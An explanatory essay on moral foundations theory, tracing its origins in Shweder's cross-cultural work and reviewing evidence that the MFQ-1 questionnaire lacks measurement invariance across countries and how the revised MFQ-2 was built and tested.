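# Loyalty, authority and purity across cultures, and how an AI that weighted them as most of the world does would answer

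## Where the idea of several moral foundations comes from

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology theory of where moral judgments come from and why they differ between cultures. According to the theory, cultures build their moralities on a small set of basic concerns, the moral foundations. The best-known version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others have revised it since. An AI system that answers moral questions gives each of these concerns some weight, whether or not anyone chose that weight. Anyone who wants to choose the weights needs to know what the concerns are and how much they matter to different people.

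### Shweder's three ethics

Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) explains that both acts violate purity practices concerning "death pollution". A haircut doesn't injure or cheat anyone, so neither harm nor fairness explains the judgment. People in Western countries would not even think the son disrespectful.

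The case for several moral foundations comes from *Culture and moral development* (1987), by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Mahapatra and Miller. They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen from Brahmin and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in Orissa, and from Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. Their interviews used stories about food, clothing and sex roles as well as harm and injustice. All the Indian groups treated the local practices as obligations that hold for everyone, everywhere, while the Americans judged some of them to be mere conventions.

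This conflicted with the moral psychology of the time. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, described moral development in every culture as a growing understanding of justice. Carol Gilligan added care. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg, limited the moral domain to justice, rights and welfare and classed most other rules as social conventions. For example, a boy who wears jeans to a school that requires a uniform breaks a convention. Children say he is wrong to wear them there, but that the same clothes would be fine at another school. They say hitting is wrong in any country, even if adults were to allow it. The haircut rule is a convention by Turiel's definition, but the people who lived by it did not see it as one.

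Shweder went on to distinguish three "ethics" in the way people talk about morality, each with its own view of what the moral world contains. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) summarizes them. In the ethic of autonomy, the moral world contains individuals, and moral rules protect their choices, rights and welfare. In the ethic of community, it contains families, institutions and other groups in which each person has a role, and the main virtues are duty, respect and loyalty. In the ethic of divinity, it contains souls that live in bodies, and moral rules cover food and sex because they must protect the soul from degradation. Shweder argued that the secular West had narrowed morality to autonomy, while other cultures often draw on more than one of the three.

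Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indian informants might have seen harm where the Americans saw none. One of Shweder's stories was about a widow who eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will therefore act on her urges and offend the spirit of her dead husband. An American who believed this might condemn her too. If Turiel was right, the two cultures disagreed about the facts, and morality was about harm in both.

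### Harmless but offensive acts

To test this, Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote stories about acts that harm nobody but offend many people, and asked each participant whether anyone was hurt (*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, 1993). A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Only adults heard the last story, in which a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. For comparison, they also included a story about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, and two about plain breaches of convention.

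They interviewed 360 people in twelve groups of 30. The groups were adults of 19 to 26 and children of 10 to 12, of high and low socioeconomic status, in three cities: Recife in the poor north-east of Brazil, Porto Alegre in its prosperous south, and Philadelphia. The adults of high status were university students. The researchers looked for two signs that a person saw the act as a moral violation. One was the view that someone should stop or punish the actor. The other was the refusal to accept that countries may differ on the custom. These are the average percentages for the harmless stories:

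| Group | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: wrong everywhere | Children: stop or punish | Children: wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 63 | 70 | 97 | 93 |
| Recife, high status | 35 | 26 | 85 | 82 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 57 | 64 | 58 | 86 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 34 | 29 | 42 | 58 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 63 | 63 | 69 | 72 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 19 | 14 | 34 | 25 |

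Among adults, class mattered far more than country. In Philadelphia, 80% of the low-status adults would have stopped or punished the family that ate its dog, compared with 10% of the students at the University of Pennsylvania. The poorer Philadelphians answered much as the poorer adults in Recife did. Haidt later summarized the whole study as showing much greater variation by class within nations than between Brazil and the United States. That is a fair summary of the adults but a poor one of the children, because both rich and poor children in Recife wanted the people in nearly every story punished. On that question, a child's city made more difference than class.

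Turiel's explanation does not fit these results well. Adults mentioned a victim in 38% of cases, usually the actor (who might feel guilty or fall ill), and the rate did not differ significantly by class or city. The class difference in verdicts remained when the researchers kept only the answers of people who had called an act harmless and also said it would bother them to see it. In the four groups that mostly permitted the acts, perceived harm matched a person's verdict on whether an act was "wrong everywhere" better than being bothered did. In the seven groups that mostly condemned them, being bothered matched the verdict 70% of the time and perceived harm only 56%.

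The study has weaknesses. In Philadelphia, all the low-status participants were Black and all the high-status ones White, so the effects of class and race can't be separated there, although the class difference also appeared in Porto Alegre, where every participant was White. The kissing story was meant to be harmless, but most adults saw some potential harm in it. The study also found little sign of the ethic of divinity, as people explaining their verdicts rarely mentioned sin, disgust or human dignity except when discussing the chicken. The Philadelphia students appealed to harm, rights or free choice in 59% of their explanations. Low-status adults in Recife did so in 15%, and more often spoke of duty and respect or just repeated the rule, such as that it is wrong to eat your dog.

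### From three ethics to five foundations

Shweder's ethics classify what people say about morality, and Haidt wanted to know what psychological mechanisms underlie it. In *Intuitive ethics* (2004), Haidt and Joseph compared five works: two on human universals, two on how values vary between cultures, and one by the primatologist Frans de Waal on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the kinds of social situation to which people or chimpanzees react with clear approval or disapproval, and counted how many works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity because of research on disgust, including their own. They mentioned loyalty only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth foundation, and it became one in later papers.

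Haidt and Joseph compared these shared intuitions to taste receptors. The tongue has only a few kinds, and cuisines that differ enormously all have to please it. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) defines "innate" as "organized in advance of experience", which leaves plenty of room for experience to revise the result. It cites an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes learned the fear from one video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake, but learned nothing from a video of the same reaction to plastic flowers. The theory holds that children likewise learn some moral rules easily, and that their culture determines which ones they practise. A girl in a traditional Hindu household and a girl in a secular American one start with the same preparedness for hierarchy, but only the first grows up bowing to elders and guests,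 which she does without thinking as an adult.

Care is the concern to avoid physical and emotional harm to others, and people feel it when they pity a crying child. Fairness concerns cheating and giving back what one owes, as when students who share a kitchen complain about someone who takes more than a fair share of the food. Atari and colleagues later split fairness into equality and proportionality. Loyalty is the concern to stand by one's own group, from a team to a country, and football supporters find it lacking in a player who leaves for the rival club. Authority covers deference to legitimate authorities and respect for tradition. Some adults, for example, still find it hard to call an elderly person by first name. Purity, called "sanctity" in the 2013 chapter, is the concern to avoid bodily and spiritual contamination or degradation. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat the family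 dog, but cannot name a victim, is probably responding to this concern.

Haidt and Graham match the five to Shweder's scheme: care and fairness belong to autonomy, loyalty and authority to community, and purity to divinity.

### What counts as a foundation

A common complaint was that the list was arbitrary, since it came out of a reading of five works. Graham and colleagues answered with five criteria for counting something as a foundation:

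1. People apply the concern to third parties. They condemn acts that have no direct consequences for themselves, and gossip is a good place to look for this.
2. The reaction is fast and emotional, so that a picture or a one-sentence story can set it off.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures. It need not be universal, because a culture can suppress a foundation.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, from other primates or from children too young to have learned the reaction by teaching.
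5. An evolutionary model, preferably one that already exists, explains what advantage the trait gave.

A candidate foundation must also be distinct from those already on the list. Graham and colleagues therefore rejected equality in 2013 as a special case of fairness, but several of them reversed that decision ten years later.

Graham and colleagues think fairness meets all five criteria extremely well, though they admit that the laboratory evidence for it in other primates is disputed. Nobody had yet shown that infants react to breaches of authority, and there was no evidence for purity from infants or other primates. They presume that purity evolved last, perhaps together with religion in the past one or two hundred thousand years. Even if they are right, purity has the weakest case for innateness of the five. They also treat the list as open, with liberty, ownership, honesty and efficiency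 as possible additions. Some critics would instead reduce every moral judgment to perceived harm.

### Individualizing and binding foundations

The theory's founders sorted the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing", because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are "binding", because they hold groups and institutions together. Landy and Bartels (2018) trace this distinction to papers from 2007 and 2009. The distinction was always approximate, because fairness can apply between groups, as in retaliation for an attack by outsiders, and purity can concern one person alone, as in a rule against impure thoughts. Data from many countries have since shown that the two-group structure is not universal.

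The theory became known through research on American politics. Haidt and Graham asked 1,613 people online how relevant 15 considerations were when they decided whether something was right or wrong. There were three considerations for each foundation. One for loyalty was whether someone had betrayed his or her group, and one for purity was whether someone had done something disgusting. Liberals rated the care and fairness items as more relevant than conservatives did, and conservatives gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and purity. The difference was largest at the ends of the political scale, where extreme liberals rated only care and fairness as highly relevant and extreme conservatives rated all five foundations about equally. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found the same pattern in four studies using several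 methods, and other researchers have since replicated it. Atari and colleagues note that liberals score only slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness.

Haidt and Graham concluded that conservatives who oppose same-sex marriage, for example, may have moral motives that liberals do not recognize as moral. The psychologist John Jost objected that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could legitimize jingoism, blind obedience or racism. Graham and colleagues accepted part of this objection. They wrote that some of their earlier papers had blurred the line between describing a morality and endorsing it, and they now offer the theory purely as a description of the moralities that exist.

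### WEIRD populations

Haidt and Graham also wrote that a morality using all five foundations is normal across human societies, and that the narrower liberal morality needs a special explanation. Most psychological research is a poor test of this claim because its participants typically come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues introduced the term in 2010. According to Graham and colleagues, such societies are arguably the worst places to look for moral foundations, because they have narrowed the moral domain to leave individuals as free as possible to pursue their own projects. For example, a psychologist who had interviewed only the Philadelphia students in 1993 would have concluded that people seldom treat harmless acts as a moral matter.

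The choice of topics can be as narrow as the choice of participants. Haidt and Graham reviewed four years of abstracts in *Social Justice Research*, the journal that published their own article. They found that 78% of the articles were closely related to fairness and only one referred to purity.

Whether people are WEIRD depends on more than their country, though. The low-status adults in Philadelphia lived in a rich Western democracy, but their judgments about the flag, the dog and the chicken were closer to those of poor adults in Recife than to those of students at the nearby university.

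## Why the first questionnaire could not compare countries

Interviews like those in Recife and Philadelphia take a lot of work, so researchers who want to compare many populations usually use a questionnaire. Graham, Haidt and the psychologist Brian Nosek wrote one for moral foundations theory, and Graham and colleagues published a validation study in 2011. The questionnaire is now called the MFQ-1 because a revised version followed in 2023. Researchers have used it in hundreds of studies. The MFQ-1 is reasonable for comparing individual American volunteers, but its average scores are not a sound basis for comparing countries.

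### The two parts of the MFQ-1

The form that Graham, Haidt and Nosek released in 2008 as the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* has 30 scored items in two parts. In the "relevance" part, people rate how relevant 15 considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the "judgments" part, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each part has three items for each foundation. These are some of them:

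| Foundation | Relevance: whether or not... | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Care | someone cared for someone weak or vulnerable | Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue. |
| Fairness | someone acted unfairly | Justice is the most important requirement for a society. |
| Loyalty | someone's action showed love for his or her country | I am proud of my country's history. |
| Authority | someone conformed to the traditions of society | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn. |
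| Purity | someone did something disgusting | Chastity is an important and valuable virtue. |

Two more items are included to identify people who are not paying attention. One is whether someone was good at math, which almost no one who reads it will call relevant to right and wrong.

A person's score for a foundation is the sum of six answers, so it runs from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. A short form has 20 items, four for each foundation. Haidt wrote on the website of his book The Righteous Mind that the scale began with 40 items and that 20 is the fewest he and his colleagues are willing to endorse.

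The items for a single foundation can be very different. The purity items cover disgusting acts, chastity and whether God would approve, and the last of these partly measures how religious a person is. The loyalty items include pride in one's country's history and standing by relatives who have done wrong, and many people would agree with only one of these.

In the 2011 study, Graham and colleagues found that the scores were related to other measures as the theory predicts. In the examples Atari and colleagues list, people with high care scores also scored high on empathy, and people with high purity scores were more easily disgusted and attended religious services more often. Graham and colleagues also found that a model with five separate foundations fit the answers better than a model with two groups of foundations or a single general morality.

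The participants were visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people fill in questionnaires to learn about their morality. All of them answered in English, 80% were from the United States, and the average participant had at least finished college. Western democracies made up 94.7% of the sample, and Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia together made up the other 5.3%.

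Graham and colleagues nevertheless compared East and West. Participants from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than those from the United States, Canada, Britain and Western Europe, and very slightly higher on care, fairness and authority. All the differences were small. The purity result fits what anthropologists had reported about South Asia, but an Indian who finds an American website and answers its questions in English is unlikely to be typical of India. Even a better sample would not have been enough, because the questions may not measure the same things in both places.

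### Measurement invariance

Nobody can observe a person's concern for purity directly. Researchers infer it from answers, and their usual model treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying concern + error

The underlying concern, which statisticians call a factor, is what the items for one foundation have in common. The loading is how much the answer rises when the concern rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose concern is at zero on its scale. Error covers everything else, such as a misread word or a bad mood.

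Suppose that people in two countries, A and B, have the same concern for purity, averaging 2 units, and that every purity item has a loading of 0.8 in both. The intercept is 0.9 in A and 1.4 in B. The average answer is then 0.9 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5 in A, and 1.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.0 in B. Over six items, A scores 15 and B scores 18. A researcher who sees only the scores will conclude that people in B care more about purity. Surveying more people makes this false difference look more certain, because random errors cancel out in a large sample but the difference in intercepts remains. Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If the average concern in B were only 1.375 units, both countries would score 15.

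Intercepts might differ for several ordinary reasons. One is response style, a habit of answering high, low or in the middle whatever the question. Another is translation, since a word like "chastity" may sound stern in one language and quaint in another. An item can also touch on something specific to one country. A German who is devoted to family, friends and country may still hesitate to agree with "I am proud of my country's history", and would then give a lower answer without being any less loyal.

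A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test for this in steps, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in every group. If the chastity item goes with the other purity items in one country but with the authority items in another, the two purity scores are about different things.
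- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so that a unit of concern moves the answers by the same amount everywhere. This is enough for comparing relationships, such as whether religious people score higher on purity to the same degree in two countries.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then does a difference between two averages reflect a difference in the underlying concern.

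The level of invariance a study needs depends on its question. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, a comparison of Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, stopped at the metric level because it compared relationships rather than averages. Ranking countries by their purity scores would require the scalar level.

To run the test, researchers specify which items belong to which factor, and software estimates the loadings and intercepts that best reproduce the answers. The researchers then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts too, and check how much worse the model fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which shows how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and by convention a good model has at least 0.95.

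### Twenty-seven countries, one at a time

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier of the University of Oregon tried to run these tests on the short form in 27 countries. They used data from the Survey of World Views, conducted online at universities and colleges in 2012. Participants were paid, and their average age ranged from 20 to 26 by country. Most answered in an official language of their own country. Samples ranged from 139 people in Mexico to 411 in Morocco. Iurino and Saucier randomly divided the countries into three sets of nine, each spread as evenly as possible across the world's regions. If the theory's model failed in one set, they could revise it there and test the revised model on the next.

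The first set of countries contained the United States, Germany, Greece, Turkey, Kenya, India, Malaysia, Taiwan and Argentina. When the five-factor model was fitted in each of the nine, the software estimated at least one correlation between two foundations at above 1, which is impossible. This usually happens when a model has more factors than the data support. The United States was among the nine, so bad translation can't be the whole explanation.

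Iurino and Saucier then pooled the data from the nine countries, after removing the differences between the countries' averages, and looked for the five factors closest to those of the 2011 study. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the factor they were supposed to measure. The items about compassion and hurting a defenceless animal loaded most strongly on fairness instead. Of the four loyalty items, only the one about love of country loaded most strongly on loyalty.

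Much of the rearrangement followed the format of the questions, so the answers depended to a fair extent on how the researchers asked. People who agreed that men and women have different roles also tended to agree that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural and that one should stand by one's family. In the theory, these items belong to three different foundations, but all of them come from the judgments part. The items about disgusting acts, betrayal and disrespect for authority formed another cluster, and all of those come from the relevance part. Only the fairness factor drew substantially on both formats.

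The repaired model allowed some items to belong to several factors. It ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but fitted well only in Morocco. Iurino and Saucier tested invariance across those six. The comparative fit index was 0.87 when only the structure had to match, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts. Comparing averages assumes equal intercepts, and that assumption was badly wrong even in the countries where the model worked best. In the last set of nine countries, the repaired model ran only in Brazil and Singapore, and a modified version ran in those two and Ethiopia. Neither ran properly in England or Japan.

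Iurino and Saucier gave several reasons for caution. Their samples were much smaller than those of 2011, their participants had less personal interest in the questions, and everyone saw the items in the same order, which may have made neighbouring answers more alike. The short form also has few items for separating five foundations and two question formats. But two other questionnaires did better in the same survey. One of them, on general beliefs about how the world works, had estimation problems in only two countries. An international team had developed that questionnaire from the start, whereas researchers developed the MFQ-1 in the West and later took it to other countries.

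Failures of this kind are common in psychology. *Investigating measurement invariance of the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire-8 (ERQ-8) across 29 countries* tested a short questionnaire on how people manage their feelings, and its original structure held in 14 of the 29 countries. In those 14 the loadings were equal but the intercepts were not, so the averages were not comparable even there. Exact scalar invariance is a demanding standard across dozens of countries, and later work on the revised moral foundations questionnaire used a more tolerant method called alignment. The MFQ-1, however, mostly failed well before the scalar level.

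### Thirty societies in two blocs

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They tested the questionnaire's short form in 30 societies, which they compared as two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. They found the five-factor structure in both groups and took this as support for the theory's claim that there are at least five moralities.

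The two teams almost certainly used different data. The 30 societies are very probably those of Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories in many countries repeated 28 psychology studies. Two of the three authors, Yilmaz and Alper, published *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism is stronger in WEIRD societies* (2019) in the same year, using the moral foundations answers of 7,263 people in 30 Many Labs 2 countries. Thirteen of those countries are also among Iurino and Saucier's 27, but the participants are different. The Many Labs 2 questionnaire had only three items for each foundation, 15 in all, fewer than Haidt is willing to endorse.

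Pooling countries into blocs makes a five-factor model easier to fit, because several thousand people give much steadier estimates of how the items correlate than a few hundred people in one country. With the smaller sample, the software may fail to fit the model at all. But pooling can also create a pattern that exists in no single country. Suppose Brazilians answer high on every loyalty item and Japanese people answer low, but within each country the items are unrelated. In the combined data, people who answer high on one loyalty item will tend to answer high on the others, so the items will look like a single factor. To rule this out, Iurino and Saucier removed the differences between countries before pooling.

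Differences inside a bloc can also cancel out. A non-WEIRD bloc might contain two equally large countries. At the same level of concern, people in one might answer half a point higher than people in the WEIRD bloc, and people in the other half a point lower. The two blocs would then have the same average intercept, so a test between blocs would not detect these differences, but a comparison of either country with the United States would be off by half a point.

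The blocs are rather odd. In *A Problem in Theory and More*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues re-examined how Many Labs 2 had sorted its countries. The project scored each country on the five parts of the WEIRD label, combined the scores and split the list at the average. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the same group as China and India. The project counted the American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, as not rich. Of all participants, 39% were in the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also used cultural distance, a number from 0 to 1 for how far a country's answers to value surveys differ from those of the United States. The average for Many Labs 2 participants was 0.062, less than the distance between the United States and Germany (0.069). Many of the participants outside the United States were also migrants to the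 country where they took part, including up to 61% of those in the Emirates.

Testing country by country is the better method for comparing countries, although it needs larger samples than Iurino and Saucier had. The two teams disagree less about whether countries can be compared than their conclusions suggest. Doğruyol and colleagues report that the five factors appear in both blocs "although loadings of items differ", which is configural invariance without metric invariance. Even if their result is right, it does not justify comparing the blocs' average scores.

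### Iran, Pakistan and students in the West

Studies of single populations mostly reach the same conclusion. In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) compared Iranians with Americans and found that the MFQ-1 failed tests of configural, metric and scalar invariance. They also had difficulty translating some items, including "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural." A translator has to decide what "unnatural" means there, and the English word has associations with sex and religion that its translation may not have.

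The same researchers drew a network for each country, in which lines join items that people tend to answer alike. The American network had two separate clusters, which match the individualizing and binding groups. The Iranian network was densely connected throughout. Iranians' concern for the weak is apparently harder to separate from their respect for tradition, so the two-group scheme that describes Americans well would be misleading in Iran. A study of young Muslim adults in Punjab, Pakistan, also concluded that the MFQ-1 could not reliably measure the five foundations.

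The problem also appears within the United States, between groups that share a language. Davis and colleagues (2016) found that the five-factor model fitted poorly in an American sample with more Black participants than earlier samples. They then examined each foundation separately among Black and White college students and found equal loadings but unequal intercepts. A researcher could therefore compare how strongly purity correlates with religiosity in the two groups, but could not infer from their average scores that one group cares more about purity than the other.

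In the United Kingdom, Harper and Rhodes (2021) could not reproduce the five factors and proposed two instead, "compassion" and "traditionalism". For *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave the Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students at a university in Ghent, Belgium. The five-factor model did not run because the software could not separate fairness from purity. The five foundations also scored only 0.41 to 0.53 on a measure of how far answers to items within the same foundation agree, for which the usual minimum is 0.70. De Buck and Pauwels then used a three-factor model, which matches Shweder's three ethics, but it fitted poorly and its loadings differed between men and women. So the short form could not support a comparison of male and female students at the same university.

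In the questionnaire's favor, studies in New Zealand, Sweden and Turkey found that five factors described the answers better than simpler alternatives did. However, Atari and colleagues point out that the fit in studies of this kind was still well below the usual standards. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, retested the existing models, confirmed that they fit poorly, and had to build a new one to get a good fit.

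### Published comparisons that these results undermine

The East–West comparison of 2011 is the clearest example of the problem. It compared averages, so it needed scalar invariance, and nobody had shown that the MFQ-1 has it. The differences were also small enough that a modest shift in intercepts could produce or hide them. Iurino and Saucier name a second study that drew conclusions from averages too early, in which van Leeuwen and colleagues (2012) reported that people in regions with more infectious disease put more weight on group-focused moral concerns. That may be true, but regions with more disease also tend to be poorer and less Western, and people there may answer the items differently for reasons unrelated to their morality.

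Comparing relationships across countries requires only equal loadings, but Doğruyol and colleagues found that the loadings differ. This affects a study by two of those colleagues, Yilmaz and Alper, who used the Many Labs 2 data to compare people's endorsement of the binding foundations with their answers to three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, soup and salad cost $5.50 together, and the soup costs a dollar more than the salad. Many people say that the salad costs $4.50, but it costs $2.25. In the WEIRD countries, each additional correct answer was associated with a binding score 0.136 points lower. In the non-WEIRD countries, there was no relationship. Yilmaz and Alper concluded that the link between analytic thinking and a less traditional morality is found mainly in WEIRD countries.

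If the binding items had lower loadings outside the WEIRD countries, the relationship would look weaker there even if it were really the same. Loadings half as large would reduce the measured relationship from 0.136 to 0.068, not to zero, so unequal loadings may explain only part of the result. *How is the Big Five related to moral and political convictions* (2019) has a similar weakness. It covers the same number of people and countries, and concludes that some links between personality traits and moral foundations vary with how WEIRD a country is.

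None of this shows that people in Asia care no more about purity than Americans do, or that people outside the West have fewer than five foundations. *The WEIRD instrument problem and systematic bias in psychological research* argues that a questionnaire designed for one population can make people elsewhere look simpler than they are. Psychologists have repeatedly found less complex personality structures outside WEIRD populations, and the paper attributes this to Western questionnaires. Answers from Kenya or Nepal could fail to separate the five foundations for the same reason, because Americans chose the items that best separate the foundations among Americans. Atari and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop the MFQ-1, wrote that it was unclear whether the theory or the questionnaire was at fault.

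## How the revised questionnaire was built and tested

Either the theory or the questionnaire could have caused the MFQ-1's failures, so Atari and colleagues revised both. They tested every version of the items in at least two countries. Their MFQ-2 has 36 items, six for each of six foundations. It is much better than the MFQ-1 for comparing countries, although purity remains a problem.

### From 116 items to 36

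The MFQ-2 has no relevance part. Relevance items had made the scores less consistent, and some researchers had misused them by leaving out the judgments part. All the new items are statements, such as "We all need to learn from our elders." Participants rate how well each one describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). The old judgments part asked how much people agreed with each statement, a format that survey researchers warn against, partly because some people agree with almost anything. Many of the new items describe a feeling, such as being upset by disloyalty, because moral foundations theory treats moral judgment as quick and emotional.

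Mohammad Atari wrote 20 to 25 items for each foundation, his co-authors added others, and over seven meetings they settled on 116. They then cut the list in four rounds, each with new participants:

| Round | Countries | Participants | Items tested | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | India, United States | 840 | 116 | 90 |
| September 2020 | India, United States, Iran | 971 | 90 | 71 |
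| January 2021 | United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | 71 | 50, including one new item |
| May 2021 | 19 other countries | 3,902 | 50 | 36 |

The researchers removed items that almost everyone endorsed or rejected, items that had little in common with the others for the same foundation, and items that repeated one another. The statement about calling some acts wrong because they are unnatural, which had been hard to translate in the earlier Iranian study, was a candidate but is not in the final list.

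The researchers added Iran in the second round because the MFQ-1 had fitted so badly there, and because Iran is about as culturally distant from the United States as from China. They had planned on 200 Iranians but stopped at 100, since the survey was long and sanctions prevented them from paying anyone. In the third round they added Ecuador and China because the two are culturally distant from the United States and from each other. This was also the first round in which the samples resembled the national populations in age, gender and education. For the last round, an online panel company recruited about 205 people in each of the 19 countries. Participants answered in Spanish, English, French, Arabic, Japanese or Russian.

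Atari and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they call their item pool completely new. The items about chastity, compassion for those who suffer and teaching children respect for authority closely resemble items in the MFQ-1.

A more serious weakness is that all 36 items are worded so that a higher answer means more moral concern. The original pool included some reversed items, such as "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life." Atari and colleagues found that Americans who endorsed this item tended to have low care scores on the MFQ-1 (a correlation of −0.35), but the two were almost unrelated in India (−0.05). They dropped the item after the first round. Without reversed items, a person who habitually gives high answers will score high on all six foundations, and researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether this reflects habit or strong moral concern.

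The data also left open how many foundations there are. In the second round, a standard method for choosing the number of factors gave between five and seven, depending on the settings. The researchers specified six to match their revised theory.

### Equality and proportionality

Suppose two colleagues earn a $1,000 bonus for a project, and one of them did 70% of the work. An equal split gives each $500, and a proportional split gives them $700 and $300. People who care a great deal about fairness could defend either, so a single fairness score doesn't show which they would choose.

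Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and Meindl and colleagues (2019) had found that people's beliefs about fair distribution separate into two kinds. The revised theory therefore replaces fairness with equality, the concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that people are rewarded or punished according to merit or contribution. The questionnaire measures equality with items such as "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" and proportionality with items such as "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." Atari and colleagues argue that both meet the theory's criteria for a foundation. People react quickly and emotionally to breaches of either, both concerns appear early in childhood, and there is some evidence of both in other primates.

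The old MFQ-1 fairness score was closer to equality than to proportionality, at least in the United States. Among the Americans in the first round, it correlated at 0.34 with the view that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and at 0.00 with the view that hard workers should end up richer. Among the Indians, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.12. In a later, mostly American sample, the old fairness score was related more closely to the new care score (0.45) than to equality (0.33) or proportionality (0.20), so older findings about "fairness" cannot simply be relabelled as findings about equality.

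People who scored high on equality tended to score slightly higher on proportionality too, which would not happen if the two were opposite ends of one scale. The correlation averaged 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium, where the scores were almost unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Some of the Emirati correlation may come from response style, because people who answer high or low on everything raise the correlation between any two scores.

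Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more separate in WEIRD countries, but their estimate of that relationship is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, so it could easily be zero. The political difference is clearer. Across the 19 countries, people further to the right scored lower on equality and higher on proportionality, which a single fairness score would hide.

The equality items are narrower than the definition. All six are about how money, resources or rewards are shared, and none is about equal rights or equal treatment by the law. The researchers removed "I believe everyone should have equal opportunities in life" in the second round, perhaps because almost everyone endorses it. Its first-round average was 4.30 in the United States and 4.26 in India. A person who strongly supports equal rights but sees nothing wrong with large differences in income will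 get a low equality score.

### How well the items belong together

To choose the last 36 items, the researchers pooled the answers from the 19 countries and let every item load on all six factors. A good item has a high loading on its own factor and low loadings on the rest. By convention, a loading below 0.30 is too weak. These are the strongest and weakest items for each foundation:

| Foundation | Strongest item | Loading | Weakest item | Loading |
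|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Caring for people in emotional pain | 0.74 | Comforting people in hard times | 0.64 |
| Equality | A better world if all earned the same | 0.88 | Sharing rewards equally whatever the effort | 0.38 |
| Proportionality | More money for hard workers | 0.72 | Pleasure when people get recognition for merit | 0.27 |
| Loyalty | Being upset by disloyalty to one's country | 0.83 | A sports team's strength comes from loyalty | 0.10 |
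| Authority | Teaching children respect for authority | 0.59 | A strong leader is good for society | 0.32 |
| Purity | Chastity is a virtue | 0.84 | Treating the body like a temple | 0.21 |

Seven of the 36 items fall below 0.30: three for purity, two for loyalty and two for proportionality. The two strong purity items are about chastity and virginity before marriage (0.79). A third, about feeling uneasy over an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish, reaches 0.48. The items on foul language (0.29), natural medicines (0.25) and the body as a temple (0.21) have little to do with those three. The main thing the purity items have in common is a view of sexual conduct, but the purity score averages all six answers, so an opinion about natural medicine counts as much as one about chastity.

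The loyalty items are split in a similar way. The three about one's country have loadings of 0.70 to 0.83, while the three about a team or community have loadings of 0.10 to 0.37. Two of the community items asked about "country" in the original pool. Rewording them made the loyalty items less narrowly patriotic, but also less alike.

Atari and colleagues fitted the six-factor model to all 19 countries as separate groups and got a comparative fit index of 0.896. They call this strong evidence of configural invariance, which is too generous. The usual standard for a good fit is 0.95 and even the looser standard is 0.90, though another common measure of fit did meet its standard. They report 0.979 for the pooled data, but pooling hides differences between countries. They also used the same answers to choose the final items and to test them, which makes any result look somewhat better than it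 would in a new sample.

The MFQ-2 is still an improvement over the MFQ-1. Even a repaired MFQ-1 model failed to run in many of the countries Iurino and Saucier studied. Their samples were about as large as those for the MFQ-2, so small samples can't be the main reason it failed.

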